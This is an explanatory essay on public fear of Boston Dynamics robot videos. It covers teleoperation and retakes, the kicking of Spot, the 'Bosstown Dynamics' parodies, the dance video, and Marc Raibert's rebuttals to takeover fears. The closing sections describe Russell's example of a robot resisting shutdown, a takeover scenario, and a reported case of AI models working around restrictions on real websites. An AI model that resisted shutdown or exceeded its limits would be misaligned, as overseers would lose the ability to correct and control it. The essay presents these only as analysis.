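# Public fear of Boston Dynamics robot videos and Marc Raibert's response

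## What do the Boston Dynamics videos show, and what do they leave out?

Boston Dynamics is a company in Waltham, Massachusetts, that builds legged robots. Most people know it from short online videos in which its robots walk, run, climb and turn somersaults. The videos have long delighted some viewers and alarmed others, and the company's founder, Marc Raibert, has spent years responding to those who are alarmed. Whether the videos justify fear depends first on how much the robots were doing on their own.

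### Raibert, the company and the robots

Raibert was a graduate student in neurophysiology at MIT in 1974 when he followed a professor to a laboratory and saw a robot arm lying in pieces on a table. He recalls in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Marc Raibert* that this settled his career. Also as a student, he heard a talk about a six-legged robot that crept along, always keeping at least three feet on the ground to stay stable. He thought the approach was wrong because people and animals bounce, and a running animal has to predict its own motion to stay upright.

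He tried the opposite approach at the Leg Laboratory, which he started at Carnegie Mellon University and later led at MIT. Its first machines had one leg and hopped like pogo sticks. Raibert says he started at Carnegie Mellon in 1980, but *Marc Raibert*, a profile in the business directory The Org, gives January 1981. It lists him at MIT from January 1986 to May 1995. He founded Boston Dynamics in 1992, so for a few years he was a professor while running the company.

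Raibert ran the company as chief executive until about 2020. By January 2021 he was its former chief executive and current chairman, according to Crowe's *Marc Raibert on lessons learned from Atlas’ dance skills* (2021). His successor as chief executive, Robert Playter, stepped down in February 2026 after six years, according to The Pioneer's *Indian-origin AI executive Rohit Prasad named Boston Dynamics CEO* (2026). In 2022 Raibert founded a separate research laboratory, now the Robotics and AI Institute, and became its executive director. The carmaker Hyundai initially put in more than $400 million but no longer owns the institute. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, has completed its purchase, Le Fil Robotique's *SoftBank rachète le Robotics and AI Institute de Marc Raibert* (2026) reported in November.

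Bartneck (2022) recounts in *The Story Of Boston Dynamics* that American military contracts paid for the company's early work, before Google bought it in 2013 and SoftBank in 2017. Hyundai took control in June 2021 and has since bought SoftBank's remaining share.

Four Boston Dynamics robots matter here. BigDog was a four-legged load carrier with a petrol engine, built with money from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Spot is a dog-sized, four-legged robot that the company first showed in 2015 and later sold in a lighter version. The lighter design came from a request by Google co-founder Larry Page, who asked Raibert for a robot of about 60 pounds that would be less intimidating than BigDog inside a house. Atlas is a two-legged humanoid, which in 2021 stood nearly five feet tall, weighed 175 pounds and was used only for research. Handle rolled on wheels at the ends of its legs.

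### "No explanation"

Boston Dynamics did not plan its first viral video, which spread after a stranger copied it from the company's website and reposted it. Raibert came to credit YouTube with making the company well known. He tells of interviewing a salesman who remarked, fairly in Raibert's view, that nobody had heard of his own firm, though it had good products, while everybody had heard of Boston Dynamics, which had none.

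Raibert had been thinking about how his robots looked on camera since his work on the hopping machines. When his engineers put new legs on Aibo, Sony's small robot dog, so that it could run, he was disappointed with how it looked on film because it was so small that it only seemed to scamper. He was the final editor of most of the company's videos until three or four years before the podcast, which he recorded about a year after ChatGPT's release, so he stopped editing them around 2020.

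"My theory of the video is no explanation," Raibert said of his editing. He wanted the engineers to do something worth showing and then show it. He thought that if viewers could not see the achievement for themselves, it was the wrong thing to film, and that titles only slowed them down.

The videos show a somersault well, but they leave out much of what viewers needed to judge the robots, including the person with the controller, the failed runs, and the weeks of reprogramming between them. Raibert had encountered part of this problem early in his work. He found that a film of the first three-dimensional hopping machine did not impress people if it only showed the machine hopping. If they first saw how fast it fell over, they understood what it was doing when it stayed up.

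Later videos included disturbance tests. In one, an engineer pushes on a door that Spot is trying to open. In another, someone pulls on a rope to drag a robot back down the stairs it is climbing. Raibert says these scenes show "the scope of the solution", meaning that the robot can cope when things don't go as planned. They are good evidence of that, and better than an undisturbed run would be, although many viewers saw the kicking of Spot in 2015 quite differently.

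### Balance, steering and choice

A disturbance test mostly measures balance, and the principles go back to the pogo-stick machines. Their control system did three things. It kept the bounce going by estimating how high the body rose and adjusting how much energy it added. Height was the useful measure because all the energy of the bounce is in the height at the top of a hop. The system also positioned the foot relative to the centre of mass before each landing. Raibert compares this to a pole vaulter, who has to have his body in the right place when the pole sticks. Finally, it kept the body upright by applying a twisting force between leg and body, which works only while the foot is on the ground.

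Spot's software also predicts the robot's motion over the next second or two, taking into account obstacles and upcoming footholds, and works out what the legs should do. A tenth of a second later, it repeats the calculation. Engineers call this approach model predictive control, and Raibert said most of the Atlas performances the public had seen by then used it. A somersault requires planning further ahead, because the robot must leave the ground with the right momentum and rotation to land on its feet.

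For a controller like this, a shove just changes the starting point of the next calculation. The robot can stagger, put a foot out and carry on without wanting to stay standing or knowing who pushed it, though to people it looks determined, perhaps even resentful.

Viewers also can't tell from a robot's good balance who decided where it should go. DARPA set BigDog a milestone on the Guadalcanal Trail, a rough track at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia. The robot balanced itself and placed its own feet, but a skilled operator close by did all the looking and steering. If the operator made a mistake, the robot did not get up the hill. Years later the team returned with an electric forerunner of Spot. A person still had to steer it, but it was so much easier to steer that a complete amateur could take it up and down the trail on the first attempt.

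Boston Dynamics continued to use teleoperation after BigDog. When a television crew visited the workshop in 2021 for CBS News' *Boston Dynamics*, a technician was driving Atlas by remote control. He set its speed and direction, while the onboard computers controlled where the legs went and how hard they pushed. Spot's driver likewise only had to point it roughly where it should go, and the robot handled the rocks underfoot.

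A robot can move without a joystick and still not be autonomous, if autonomy means choosing actions that no person has steered or scripted. In May 2018 the company released a video of SpotMini, as it then called the smaller Spot, running through an office on its own, and disclosed that an operator had first steered the robot through, The Verge Today reported. By 2021 Spot could leave its charging station and walk alone along a route that a person had programmed. In the dance videos, the robots followed a sequence on a fixed timeline and did not hear the music or watch each other.

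The robots were partly autonomous and could make narrow choices about how to move. Spot used its cameras to avoid obstacles along its route, and Atlas picked out surfaces it could step on, assigned footsteps to them and adjusted its stride to hit them, all within milliseconds. Raibert separates "athletic intelligence", which covers posture, energy and footing, from "cognitive intelligence", which covers plans, decisions and reasoning. He told CBS News that Atlas had mostly athletic intelligence. It could walk in a circle on command but could not go and find him a soda. Spot had needed years of programming to open a door, and a person still had to tell it where the hinges were.

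A robot that turned on people of its own accord would need to pick a target and form a plan, and nothing in these videos required either. A robot steered by a person can still hurt someone, but the danger then comes from the operator. That fear is different from the fear of a machine uprising and has different remedies. Since the videos rarely identified the operator or the script, viewers had little to help them tell the two apart.

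### How many tries?

Raibert's best-known example of the work behind a finished clip is a video of Atlas bounding up three large steps. It took 109 attempts over about six weeks, and the company filmed every one. In some attempts, the robot collapsed as soon as someone told it to go. In others, its perception failed and it missed the step, or a part broke and oil sprayed out.

The engineers were reprogramming Atlas throughout, so the later attempts tested a different controller from the earlier ones, and the results should not be read as a success rate of one in 109. Raibert says that once Atlas had managed the climb, it succeeded a high percentage of the time. He denies that showing the successful run is cheating, because it shows what the robot had learned to do by then.

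That is a reasonable defence, but he gave no figure for the "high percentage". Viewers can't work one out from the clip, because a robot that succeeds once in twenty runs can produce the same footage as one that fails once in twenty. The 109 attempts were also all at one set of blocks, so they show little about whether Atlas could follow someone up unfamiliar stairs at home.

### The complaint of October 2018

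These gaps led to a public dispute. On 11 October 2018, Boston Dynamics released a video of Atlas jumping over a log and leaping up steps, which IEEE Spectrum's *Boston Dynamics' Atlas Robot Shows Off Parkour Skills* compared to a parkour runner's moves. The usual headlines about murderous robots followed, and journalists and people working in AI vented their irritation on Twitter. Axios' *Boston Dynamics’ inscrutable robots* collected their reactions.

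Hal Hodson, a technology reporter at the Economist, doubted that Atlas could find its way out of a random hotel room, and thought it had no hope of crossing Central Park. He wrote that the videos left people believing robots could already do such things, and that they were not stupid to think so, given the presentation. He suggested giving the number of runs behind each video and showing what the robot perceives. Jack Clark, a former Bloomberg reporter then working on policy at OpenAI, said that for years Boston Dynamics' main press strategy had been to publish videos while refusing interviews and technical questions. James Vincent of the Verge had approached the company several times and "got nothing". Axios asked the company about the tweets and also got no answer.

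Other reporters had met the same silence. CBS News had tried for years to get into the workshop before its 2021 visit, and after the broadcast a writer for the trade publication The Robot Report complained that he had been trying for years too. The company did disclose some information, however. Its note about the operator in the SpotMini video, published five months before the row, was the sort of disclosure Hodson wanted.

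Within days of the Atlas video's release, Raibert conceded at a WIRED event that it showed "not the average behavior or the typical behavior". He described it as a target for the robots to aim at. WIRED reported that the take had needed more than 20 tries. The descriptions suggest that this was the same climb as the one with 109 attempts. If so, the smaller number may cover only the filming and the larger one the whole development.

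On the podcast some years later, Raibert said he now understood the older complaint about BigDog's unseen driver. The critics had been thinking about autonomy, he said, while he and his colleagues had been thinking about mobility and wanted to show a machine using its legs to climb a hill. He added that the company had since adjusted to what people cared about and had "always tried to be honest".

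The evidence suggests that Raibert did not intend to mislead anyone, but that the videos could still do so. Nobody in the 2018 dispute accused the company of faking anything, and Axios accepted that it had never explicitly claimed its robots could do something they couldn't. The problem was the company's rule for editing the videos. An engineer who watched BigDog climb would ask who was driving, but most people would not think to ask, and without a caption they had no way to find out.

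The company has since become more open. In 2021 it published a film about training Atlas for a parkour course. The film shows the failed attempts, the hydraulic leaks, the repairs and the people who dealt with them. The Robot Report's *Perception improving Atlas leaps and bounds* called it the writer's favourite of all the company's videos. In May 2026 the company explained how it trains Atlas with reinforcement learning, a method in which software improves through trial and reward.

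The robots have also changed, so the limits Hodson described are those of the 2018 Atlas. In August 2025, Boston Dynamics and Toyota Research Institute (2025) showed Atlas, controlled by a single learned model, autonomously working through a long series of tasks that combined walking with handling objects. Hyundai plans to use Atlas in one of its American factories from 2028, starting with parts sequencing, according to Just Auto.

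## How did people react to the kicking, the parodies and the dance?

The questions about drivers and retakes mostly troubled journalists and engineers. The wider public had first been upset to see a man kick a robot that looked like a dog.

### Kicking Spot

Boston Dynamics released "Introducing Spot" on 9 February 2015, and the video drew more than 3 million views within days. The original 160-pound Spot walks down an office corridor until a man steps out and kicks it. It staggers but stays upright. Peralta (2015), in *A Robot That Just Won't Quit Even When It's Kicked*, pointed NPR's readers to the kick, 26 seconds in. In another shot, somebody swiftly kicks the robot in the side. The gentler scenes show Spot climbing stairs, trotting over rough ground with a second Spot and, in one case, wearing a reindeer costume. The video ends with a line assuring viewers that no robots were harmed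 in its making.

The company had been kicking robots for years. Vice's *People Can’t Stop Kicking Robots* called it a "signature move" and collected two earlier clips of people kicking BigDog and one of a wrecking ball swinging into a robot. But Spot looked more like a pet than the hulking BigDog did. CNNMoney's *Google wants you to kick this robot puppy* suggested that the likeness made the film hard to watch, especially for dog lovers. The Independent's *Robot dog* described a moment when Spot seems to cower, and compared the whirr of its machinery to whimpering. It added that the cowering was almost certainly partly projection and partly the mechanism that keeps the robot upright.

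Some viewers felt sorry for the robots. "Poor Spot!" wrote one Twitter user, and another told Boston Dynamics to stop kicking "those poor robots". Küster, Swiderska and Gunkel (2020), in *I saw it on YouTube!*, quote both tweets to introduce an experiment on how such videos affect viewers. A Reddit user quoted by CNNMoney knew that Spot was not sentient but still expected to feel "a twinge of guilt" after kicking it, so a better explanation of the technology would probably not have removed the guilt.

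Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, thought kicking Spot could be unethical only if the robot felt pain. Hot Air's *Is it cruel to kick a robot dog?* (2015) excerpted his remarks to CNN. He said people attribute human qualities to objects, and more readily the more lifelike the objects are. As a roboticist, he was impressed that Spot stayed upright, because robots usually fall over when kicked like that. He also cautioned that many philosophers have described animals as clockwork and still held that people must be kind to them. Kant gave the best-known argument of this kind, that cruelty to animals hardens a person towards other people. On that view, the objection to kicking Spot would concern the effect on the man and his audience, regardless of what the robot can feel.

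The animal rights organisation PETA also commented, saying that it dealt with actual animal abuse every day and "won't lose sleep over this incident". It said that kicking a four-legged robot was far better than kicking a real dog, but that most reasonable people found "even the idea of such violence inappropriate". The statement accused nobody of abuse and treated the incident as minor, but two accounts made it sound stronger. Altatis, writing for the International Business Times in Australia, reported that PETA had "slammed" the video for apparently encouraging animal abuse, and then quoted the line about not losing sleep. Küster and colleagues wrote that the outcry was so pervasive that PETA "found it necessary to get involved".

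Other people joked about revenge. TNW's *Boston Dynamics shows off new robot dog* (2015) said the company had doomed everyone. The writer asked whether the man who kicked the robot realized that robots would one day be able to search YouTube, and suggested that they might go after him and leave the robot-lovers alone. Peralta told readers who expected robots to take over the world that they now had "one more thing to fear".

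Viewers who pity Spot and viewers who joke about its revenge both see the robot as a victim of the kick. Those who joke also imagine that it remembers the kick and holds a grudge. The joke differs from fear of a robot takeover because its robots have a motive that people gave them, and anyone can stay on their good side by being polite. The Independent raised a more practical concern, the military use of such machines.

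Reporters picked these comments because they were vivid. They show the range of reactions and can't show how common each one was.

### Atlas and the hockey stick

A year later the company did the same thing to a robot shaped like a person. On 23 February 2016 it released a video of a new Atlas that carried its own power instead of trailing a cable. Atlas walks through snow, opens a door and puts boxes on shelves. A man with a hockey stick knocks a box out of its hands and shoves it about. When someone knocks Atlas over, it gets up again. Meyer (2016) wrote in Fortune that the robot behaved more like a regular person than anything the company had revealed before.

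Viewers again felt pity and made jokes about revenge. Darrow (2016), in *Robot Lovers Say ‘Stop the Abuse!’*, gathered tweets from the following day. One viewer was sad to see the robot abused and wanted the hitting to stop. Another greeted a new "robot overlord" and reminded it that they were friends, while a third was tired of overlord jokes. Hsu reported in *Google Steps Away from Humanoid Robot PR Problem* that many YouTube comments were more openly fearful, calling Atlas "terrifying" or mentioning Skynet, the artificial intelligence that destroys humanity in the *Terminator* films.

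Google owned Boston Dynamics at the time. In emails that Bloomberg News obtained, Courtney Hohne, a director of communications at Google, wrote of excitement in the technology press but also of "negative threads" about the robot "being terrifying, ready to take humans' jobs". She suggested that colleagues distance X, Google's research laboratory, from the video. Google would not comment, she wrote, because "we don't want to answer most of the Qs it triggers". Her summary combined fear of the machine itself with fear of unemployment, which call for quite different answers.

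Bloomberg also revealed that Google's parent company had put Boston Dynamics up for sale. Bloomberg's sources attributed the decision to doubts that the walking robots would become a product within the next few years, rather than to viewers' fear.

### Why hit a robot at all?

Raibert's engineering reason for disturbance tests is that a real solution can't be so narrow that it will "break at the first variation" in the robot's behaviour or its surroundings. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he looks for diligence in a team, meaning that its members stay unsatisfied until the robot can handle the bigger problem. Modelling a staircase and setting each foot carefully on each step is much easier for a robot than climbing while an engineer pulls on a rope. He also called the hockey stick "the fun part". He shows the tests because he learned from his hopping machine, which was "a so what"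 on video until viewers had seen it fall.

The engineering reason for shoving the robots is sound. People bump into things, doors stick, and a heavy robot that topples at the first nudge would endanger anyone nearby. But the test doesn't require a person to kick the robot. The wrecking ball in Vice's collection tested balance too. A person with a hockey stick makes the test easy to understand at a glance, but also makes it look like bullying. Raibert's explanation is therefore a good answer to anyone who thought the kick was pointless, but a weak one to the Reddit user who knew all along that Spot felt nothing.

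By 2018 Boston Dynamics was expecting complaints that it mistreated its robots. On 12 February it released a video in which one SpotMini opens a door and holds it for another, and the clip drew 8.3 million views in nine days. In a sequel, a man uses a hockey stick to keep SpotMini's claw off the door handle, pushes the door shut against it and then yanks a strap at its rear. This time the company wrote in the video's description that the ability to respond to such disturbances "improves successful operation of the robot" and that the testing "does not irritate or harm the robot". Futurism's *Boston Dynamics’s SpotMini Is Really, Really Determined to Open Doors* quoted both remarks.

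The jokes continued anyway. Futurism called the clip more evidence that future robots could cite to prove humans used to be mean to them. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *People freaked out after robot dogs opened a door* (2018) ended by suggesting that because people program robots with memory, the robots will inevitably remember who stood in their way. The same article had explained that a human driver pointed the claw at the handle and gave the command to go, and the robot's software then took over. Remembering where a door handle is would help with that task, but it is very different from resenting a person.

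### "Bosstown Dynamics"

In June 2019 Corridor Digital, a visual effects studio in Los Angeles, turned the joke about robots taking revenge into a video. In it, people put a humanoid robot much like Atlas through a series of drills and torment it. They hit it with a hockey stick while it handles a package and throw balls at it while it balances on boxes. Later they whip it, shoot it and make it serve cupcakes. In the end the robot takes the gun and turns it on them. A mark in the lower right-hand corner reads "Bosstown Dynamics".

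Gizmodo's *That Viral Video of a Robot Uprising Is Fake* set clips from the parody beside the real videos of 2016 and 2018 and found them very similar. The studio filmed a performer in a motion-capture suit, which records the wearer's movements, and animators then replaced the performer with a computer-generated robot that moved the same way. Xsens, which made the suit, says the team also used a green screen. One clue that the robot is fake is that the man with the hockey stick pulls his blows because he was swinging at a person, a precaution Boston Dynamics' engineers did not need to take with a real robot.

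The full video included behind-the-scenes footage that showed it was fake, but a trimmed, low-quality copy without that footage spread widely after a Twitter account posted it. Sherry and Zdanowicz, in *A video that shows a robot turning on its creators is scary*, reported for CNN that it caused concern "for both the robot and the fate of humanity". Corridor Digital and others replied with links to the original and asked for credit. The copy was later removed over copyright.

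Trimming had removed the explanation, and poor picture quality makes a small corner mark harder to read and computer graphics harder to detect. Boston Dynamics usually left its own videos unexplained, which probably also helped the parody pass as real, because viewers expected a bare clip of a robot in a plain room. Corridor Digital's robot decides it has had enough, picks its targets and acts, which the robots in the real footage did not do. Viewers who had taken good balance as a sign of a mind might not have noticed the difference.

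Not everyone who shared the clip was afraid of the robot. According to Gizmodo, most people online seemed to be cheering for it, whether or not they thought the clip was real. Pity for the robot had turned into support for its revolt.

The studio released a sequel that October, "New robot makes soldiers obsolete". Its robot shoots at targets with great accuracy while people prod and push it. The full film, about four minutes long, is hard to mistake for a weapons trial. At one point somebody releases a box of bees, and the robot's subtitles read "oh no not bees I hate bees". A disclaimer on the YouTube page called the film a comedic parody with no connection to Boston Dynamics. A day later the studio posted a video showing how it had made the film.

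The sequel was still fooling people three years later. On 27 October 2022 an Instagram user posted a few moments of it with the message "they got military robots ready for war". Facebook's system for catching misinformation flagged the post, and O'Rourke (2022) rated the claim false for the fact-checking site PolitiFact in *Parody video shows ‘military robots ready for war’*. As in 2019, someone had cut out the jokes and the disclaimer.

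The October video also concerned a different danger, since its robot is a soldier doing its job, whereas the June robot rebels. Shortly before the Instagram post, Boston Dynamics and five other robotics companies had signed an open letter pledging not to weaponise their robots. Boston Dynamics' *FAQ* also says that buyers may not use its robots as weapons or to harm or intimidate people.

### "Do You Love Me?"

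On 29 December 2020, Boston Dynamics released a video of two Atlas robots, a Spot and the wheeled Handle dancing to "Do You Love Me?", a 1962 hit by the Contours. They do the twist, the mashed potato and some ballet. In the caption, the company wrote that its "whole crew" had come together to celebrate the start of what it hoped would be a happier year.

Raibert directed the dance video, which runs for less than three minutes and took almost a year and a half to make. The choreographer, Monica Thomas, told *Dance Magazine* in "Meet the Choreographer Behind Those Dancing Robots" that she first worked out each robot's part on her own body and then hired dancers to perform the whole routine. She tried to work out Handle's part on a hoverboard, but this mostly made her nauseous. The engineers watched the dancers and said which moves would be easy, which would be hard and which scared them. They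 tried the moves in simulation and changed those that Atlas wasn't strong or fast enough to perform. Partway through, they had to upgrade Atlas's hardware so it could finish the routine without stopping.

Aaron Saunders, the company's vice president of engineering, told IEEE Spectrum that the routine was "not hand-scripted or hand-coded". This is compatible with the fixed timeline Raibert has described. People chose the steps and their order in advance, then software turned them into motions Atlas could manage. A controller kept the robot balanced as it danced, though Atlas was not using a learned controller at the time. By the end, the tools were so fast that the team created one of the ballet moves the day before filming.

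The crew filmed for two days and spent much of that time working out how to move a camera among the robots for the opening shot, which runs for two minutes without a cut. The robots sometimes stumbled and fell, and some hardware broke. Saunders said that the robots could still repeat the routine "quite reliably", and that the company tried not to show "a snippet of something that we did once". The long take is better evidence for his claim than a short clip would be, but he didn't say how many runs failed.

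The video drew about 23 million views in its first week, and the YouTube count had reached about 25 million by 11 January. WBUR's *Robots With Rhythm* reported that thousands of people applauded, while others seemed a little freaked out. Carl Bildt, the Swedish diplomat, tweeted that it was "slightly creepy, I have to admit". The photographer Jan Nicolas answered the song's question with "Not when you come to annihilate us". Popular Science's *The Boston Dynamics robots are surprisingly good dancers* said the dance might be both adorable and creepy. PC Gamer's *Boston Dynamics robots dancing to '60s rock and roll* attributed the eerie feeling to the uncanny valley, the discomfort people may feel at something almost but not quite human. Its writer also called the clip one of the best things she had seen that year.

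Saunders had heard mostly from admirers. The company received hundreds of calls and emails, many suggesting songs or moves for the next video, and his 94-year-old grandmother asked whether he had taught the robots their steps. Thomas had a friend whose three-year-old danced along every morning for a week. Neither the people who contacted the company with suggestions nor those who tweeted about annihilation are a fair sample of the public.

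The company presented the dance as fun. Saunders called the video "anchored in fun", and Raibert later said on the podcast that the dancing videos had been fun to do. In January 2021 Raibert emphasized the engineering more, pointing to the stronger Atlas and the faster tools for programming motion. He may have done so because critics, as Crowe noted, were asking why the company had spent so long on a dance.

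*Behind those dancing robots, scientists had to bust a move* (2021), an Associated Press interview carried by The Independent, reports that Raibert had not wanted "robotlike dancing". The team coordinated the hands, body and head with the beat so that "it looked like the robot was having fun". In 2018 the company had told viewers that a shove does not irritate SpotMini, but now it was working hard to make Atlas look as though it was enjoying itself. Neither robot had these feelings, but it is hard for viewers to see joy in one video and only balance control in the other, which helps to explain the unease.

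Some people did not believe the dance was real. So many readers asked the fact-checking site Snopes about it that within two days the site had published *Are These Real Dancing Robots?* (2020), which confirmed that the robots were not computer-generated. Raibert also denied that they were computer-generated. In ASU News' *Dancing Boston Dynamics robots are impressive showcase of robot capabilities* (2021), the roboticist Heni Ben Amor explained the technology to readers who had been guessing how the company did it. The company now states in its FAQ that it uses no computer-generated imagery or other editing tricks.

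In June 2019 some viewers mistook a computer-generated robot for a real one, and 18 months later some thought real robots were computer-generated. These may have been different people, and the parodies may have made a few of them suspicious. In both cases viewers could not tell from the footage alone and had to rely on a making-of film, a fact-checker or the company's word. Saunders seems to have recognized the limits of video. Asked what else people should take from the dance, he said that many people had opinions about the robots after only watching them on YouTube, and that he wanted more of them to spend time with one.

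## What has Raibert said about robots taking over, and do his arguments hold?

Marc Raibert used to joke about the fear his robots inspired. On 31 January 2017 he introduced the wheeled Handle at a conference in Beverly Hills as "what I think will be a nightmare inducing robot". Hackett (2017), in *Leaked Video Reveals ‘Nightmare Inducing’ Google Robot*, reported that the investor Steve Jurvetson filmed the demonstration on a phone and put it on YouTube. Jurvetson wrote on Facebook, "Now the scary robots have wheels."

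In October 2019, Raibert told a Wall Street Journal conference that the coverage "really bothers" him. He also told Boston.com, in *The CEO of Boston Dynamics says it ‘really bothers’ him* (2019), that he had looked at a tally of headlines and a high percentage called the robots terrifying. Mashable had published a list of the times the robots "scared the hell out of us".

Raibert admitted that his objection was partly commercial. Boston Dynamics had started leasing Spot and was building about 1,000 of the robots for work such as documenting construction sites and monitoring safety at oil and gas plants. "We're trying to sell these things," he said. That gives him a motive to play down the fear, though it doesn't make his arguments wrong. The company's reputation lasted until at least October 2026, when *Amid Its Big Humanoid Robot Rollout* (Pearl, 2026) described it as a maker of "unsettling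 robot videos" that hoped to become a normal manufacturer.

Raibert also described the fear more precisely than most headlines did. He thought people worried more about his robots going rogue than about them malfunctioning or being misused. People don't worry like this about semi-autonomous cars, or about airliners, which mostly fly on autopilot. He thought the difference was that people see intentions in machines shaped like humans or animals.

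### Films, headlines and selfies

Raibert blames films and the press for much of the fear. He told Boston.com that it is hard to find a Hollywood movie in which a robot doesn't go wrong, and that the headlines were based more on science fiction than on reality. By contrast, he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in February 2024 that when he takes Spot to his talks, people want to pose for selfies with it, operate it, pet it and put clothes on it. In 2019 Boston Dynamics made a similar point about its YouTube videos, which received at least 95 percent likes.

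These observations are probably accurate, but they prove less than he wants. Raibert said of the crowds that "maybe it's self-selecting", and it surely is, because people who dread robots don't line up to touch one. A like doesn't show that a viewer felt calm either, since people also enjoy horror films. Pedestrians are a less self-selected audience, and a humanoid robot that walked down Fifth Avenue in December 2026 turned heads and raised eyebrows, according to AFP's *Humanoid AI robot seeks to win over skeptical New Yorkers* (2026).

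The selfies also address a different worry from the one Raibert identified. Someone who puts an arm around Spot trusts that this robot, with its handler nearby, won't hurt anyone in the next minute, but can still think that later machines might escape human control. A friendly encounter may also reflect the handler's behavior more than the robot's. IBTimes UK's *An $89K AI Robot Is Learning to Interact With Humans in NYC* (2026) reported that a humanoid met visitors to Brooklyn Bridge Park in October 2026 under remote human control. The visitors were therefore partly interacting with its operator.

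Even if films did create the fear, it could still be justified. Many people learned to fear sharks from *Jaws*, but whether they are right depends on how often sharks attack. Likewise, whether people are right to fear robots depends on what robots can do and what determines their choices. Raibert's other arguments address those questions.

### A body without an ego

Raibert told Boston.com that people tended to confuse looking like a person, which means having arms and legs and being able to walk, with having emotions, a personality and an ego. He called emotions, personality and ego "the things that motivate malicious action in humans" and said his robots had none of them.

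This is a good answer to the jokes about Spot taking revenge for being kicked. Robert Playter, who succeeded Raibert as chief executive, went further on CBS's *60 Minutes* in 2021. He said the "rogue robot story" was a powerful one that people had been telling for a century, but that it was fiction because robots have no agency and don't make up their own minds about their tasks.

But a machine can do harm without malice. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, imagine humanoids working in a care home in 2036, and open with a request to run a bath, "nice and toasty". A robot with no ego could scald a frail resident by following that instruction too literally. Playter's point would still hold, because the robot would not have chosen its own task, but it would have chosen how to do it.

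Lex Fridman, the podcast's host, described to Raibert how the kind of mistake that causes an accidental scalding could grow into a takeover. A system far more intelligent than people might operate under different morals from theirs. Even if people had programmed it to do something they wanted, it could cause great harm in the process, and they might be unable to stop it or might not notice until it was too late. Researchers call such a system misaligned, meaning its goals differ from what its makers intended.

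The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses an example to explain why a misaligned system might resist people without hating them. A robot sent to fetch coffee can't fetch it if someone switches it off. If the robot is capable enough to foresee this, it has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive.

None of this applies to the robots Raibert was discussing in 2019. Spot did not model being switched off or plan to avoid it, so his conclusion about Spot was right. His argument doesn't extend to more capable machines, because it rules out only one motive for harming people, and the people most worried about takeover don't rely on that motive.

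### "As dumb as toasters"

When TIME profiled Raibert in 2023 as one of the leading people in AI, he said that robots were "as dumb as toasters" and "as dumb as doorknobs". He explained that they do what people tell them, but usually only in a well-defined environment. A robot inspecting a factory might follow one rule if something is lying on the stairs and another if the stairs are clear. It could not plan a trip to the airport, which means working back from the departure time, considering many kinds of information and arriving without too long a wait.

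This was a fair description of the robots in the videos, and it is Raibert's best reason for not fearing an uprising by them, since they couldn't plan a trip to the airport, let alone a takeover. But the argument weakens as robots improve, and Raibert founded his institute to improve them. Boston Dynamics' *Partnership will focus on using reinforcement learning* lists cognitive AI as one of the institute's four research areas, alongside athletic AI, hardware design and the ethics of robotics. Raibert told TIME that he wanted robots to be "more like people" in their ability to reason.

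Raibert described two of the institute's projects on the Lex Fridman Podcast. In "Watch Understand Do", a robot would watch a person do a task, break it into steps, match each step to a skill and then do the task itself. The team began with simple bicycle repairs, such as fitting a seat into its tube. In "Inspect Diagnose Fix", a robot would examine a broken machine, find the fault and repair it. Spot could already collect temperatures, gauge readings and sounds from factory equipment, but people or other software still had to interpret them. He called the first project "sort of science fiction" and said he was working on a longer timescale.

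Robots have improved a lot since then, especially in how they move. *Robot dog can climb stairs, navigate a forest and bound over logs* (Hughes-Castleberry, 2026) described a four-legged robot that learned through trial and reward to adapt to different ground using two gaits it already knew. *Watch a robot dog run a marathon faster than the average human* (Krywko, September 2026) reported that another robot dog completed a marathon course in just under four hours and 20 minutes on one battery charge. Programming is getting faster too. Raibert complained on the podcast that robots needed many skilled people and a long time to learn anything. Le Fil Robotique described a demonstration by his institute in which simulated robots practised in parallel to roll a tyre, and each skill took a few hours on a single graphics processor.

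General-purpose robots are still some way off. Wang Xingxing, founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, said that truly versatile humanoids could take another five to ten years if development is slow (IBTimes, *Unitree Founder Says Humanoid Robots May Take a Decade*, 2026). The roboticist Christian Hubicki thought the crashes at the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games showed how far the machines were from being useful (Fox News, *Survivor’s Christian Hubicki marvels at China’s robotics games records*, 2026).

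At an event in Abu Dhabi in October 2026, Raibert was asked about Elon Musk's goal of building billions of humanoids within five years. He answered "probably not" and said the industry was too optimistic, according to Haberler's *Boston Dynamics kurucusu Raibert, Tesla'nın robot hedefi için 'muhtemelen hayır' dedi* (2026). He was forecasting production, which doesn't settle whether people could control the robots.

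Part of Raibert's 2023 comparison is out of date. A chatbot can now plan the trip to the airport, and connecting such planning to a body is the harder problem. But an AI system that tried to take control might not need a body, because it could act through computers and through people who followed its instructions. Atlas's falls are therefore reassuring about Atlas, but they are little reason to feel reassured about AI in general.

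Progress in reasoning may also be hard for the public to see, since a robot can stand still while it works out a plan. Raibert told Fridman that athletic skill is easy to show on YouTube but that showing cognitive function is "a lot harder", and that he hadn't yet worked out how to do it. Viewers frightened by a somersault were reacting to an ability that matters less for a takeover than reasoning does.

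### Smarter people and the first atomic bomb

Raibert told Fridman he was puzzled by the conversation about artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. When Raibert asked, Fridman said that some people in the world were smarter than he was and that he didn't find this threatening. Raibert said he therefore didn't see why anyone should assume that smarter computers would be a threat. He added that computers could easily be smarter than people and still be "under our control, which is basically how computers generally are".

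Raibert is right that intelligence alone doesn't make something dangerous. But smarter people are a poor guide to how smarter machines would behave. Smarter people need food and sleep, share most of our basic interests, and live among others clever enough to catch them cheating. No person is a hundred times more intelligent than everyone else, the case Fridman went on to raise. Even among people, those with a large advantage in knowledge or organisation have often treated others badly, which is one reason we have courts and auditors.

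The second half of Raibert's argument assumes what his critics dispute. They worry that people might not be able to control a system much more capable than themselves. Our control of existing computers doesn't answer that worry, because it hasn't required us to control such a system. The claim that we control existing computers also needs qualifying. In October 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It reported that the company's models had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction when they should have stopped. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

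These incidents show that a computer can depart from its makers' instructions while trying to finish a task, even without ego or malice. They were far from a takeover, and they don't show that the models wanted power. Raibert spoke more than two and a half years before the report, when he had less reason to doubt that computers would stay within the limits people set.

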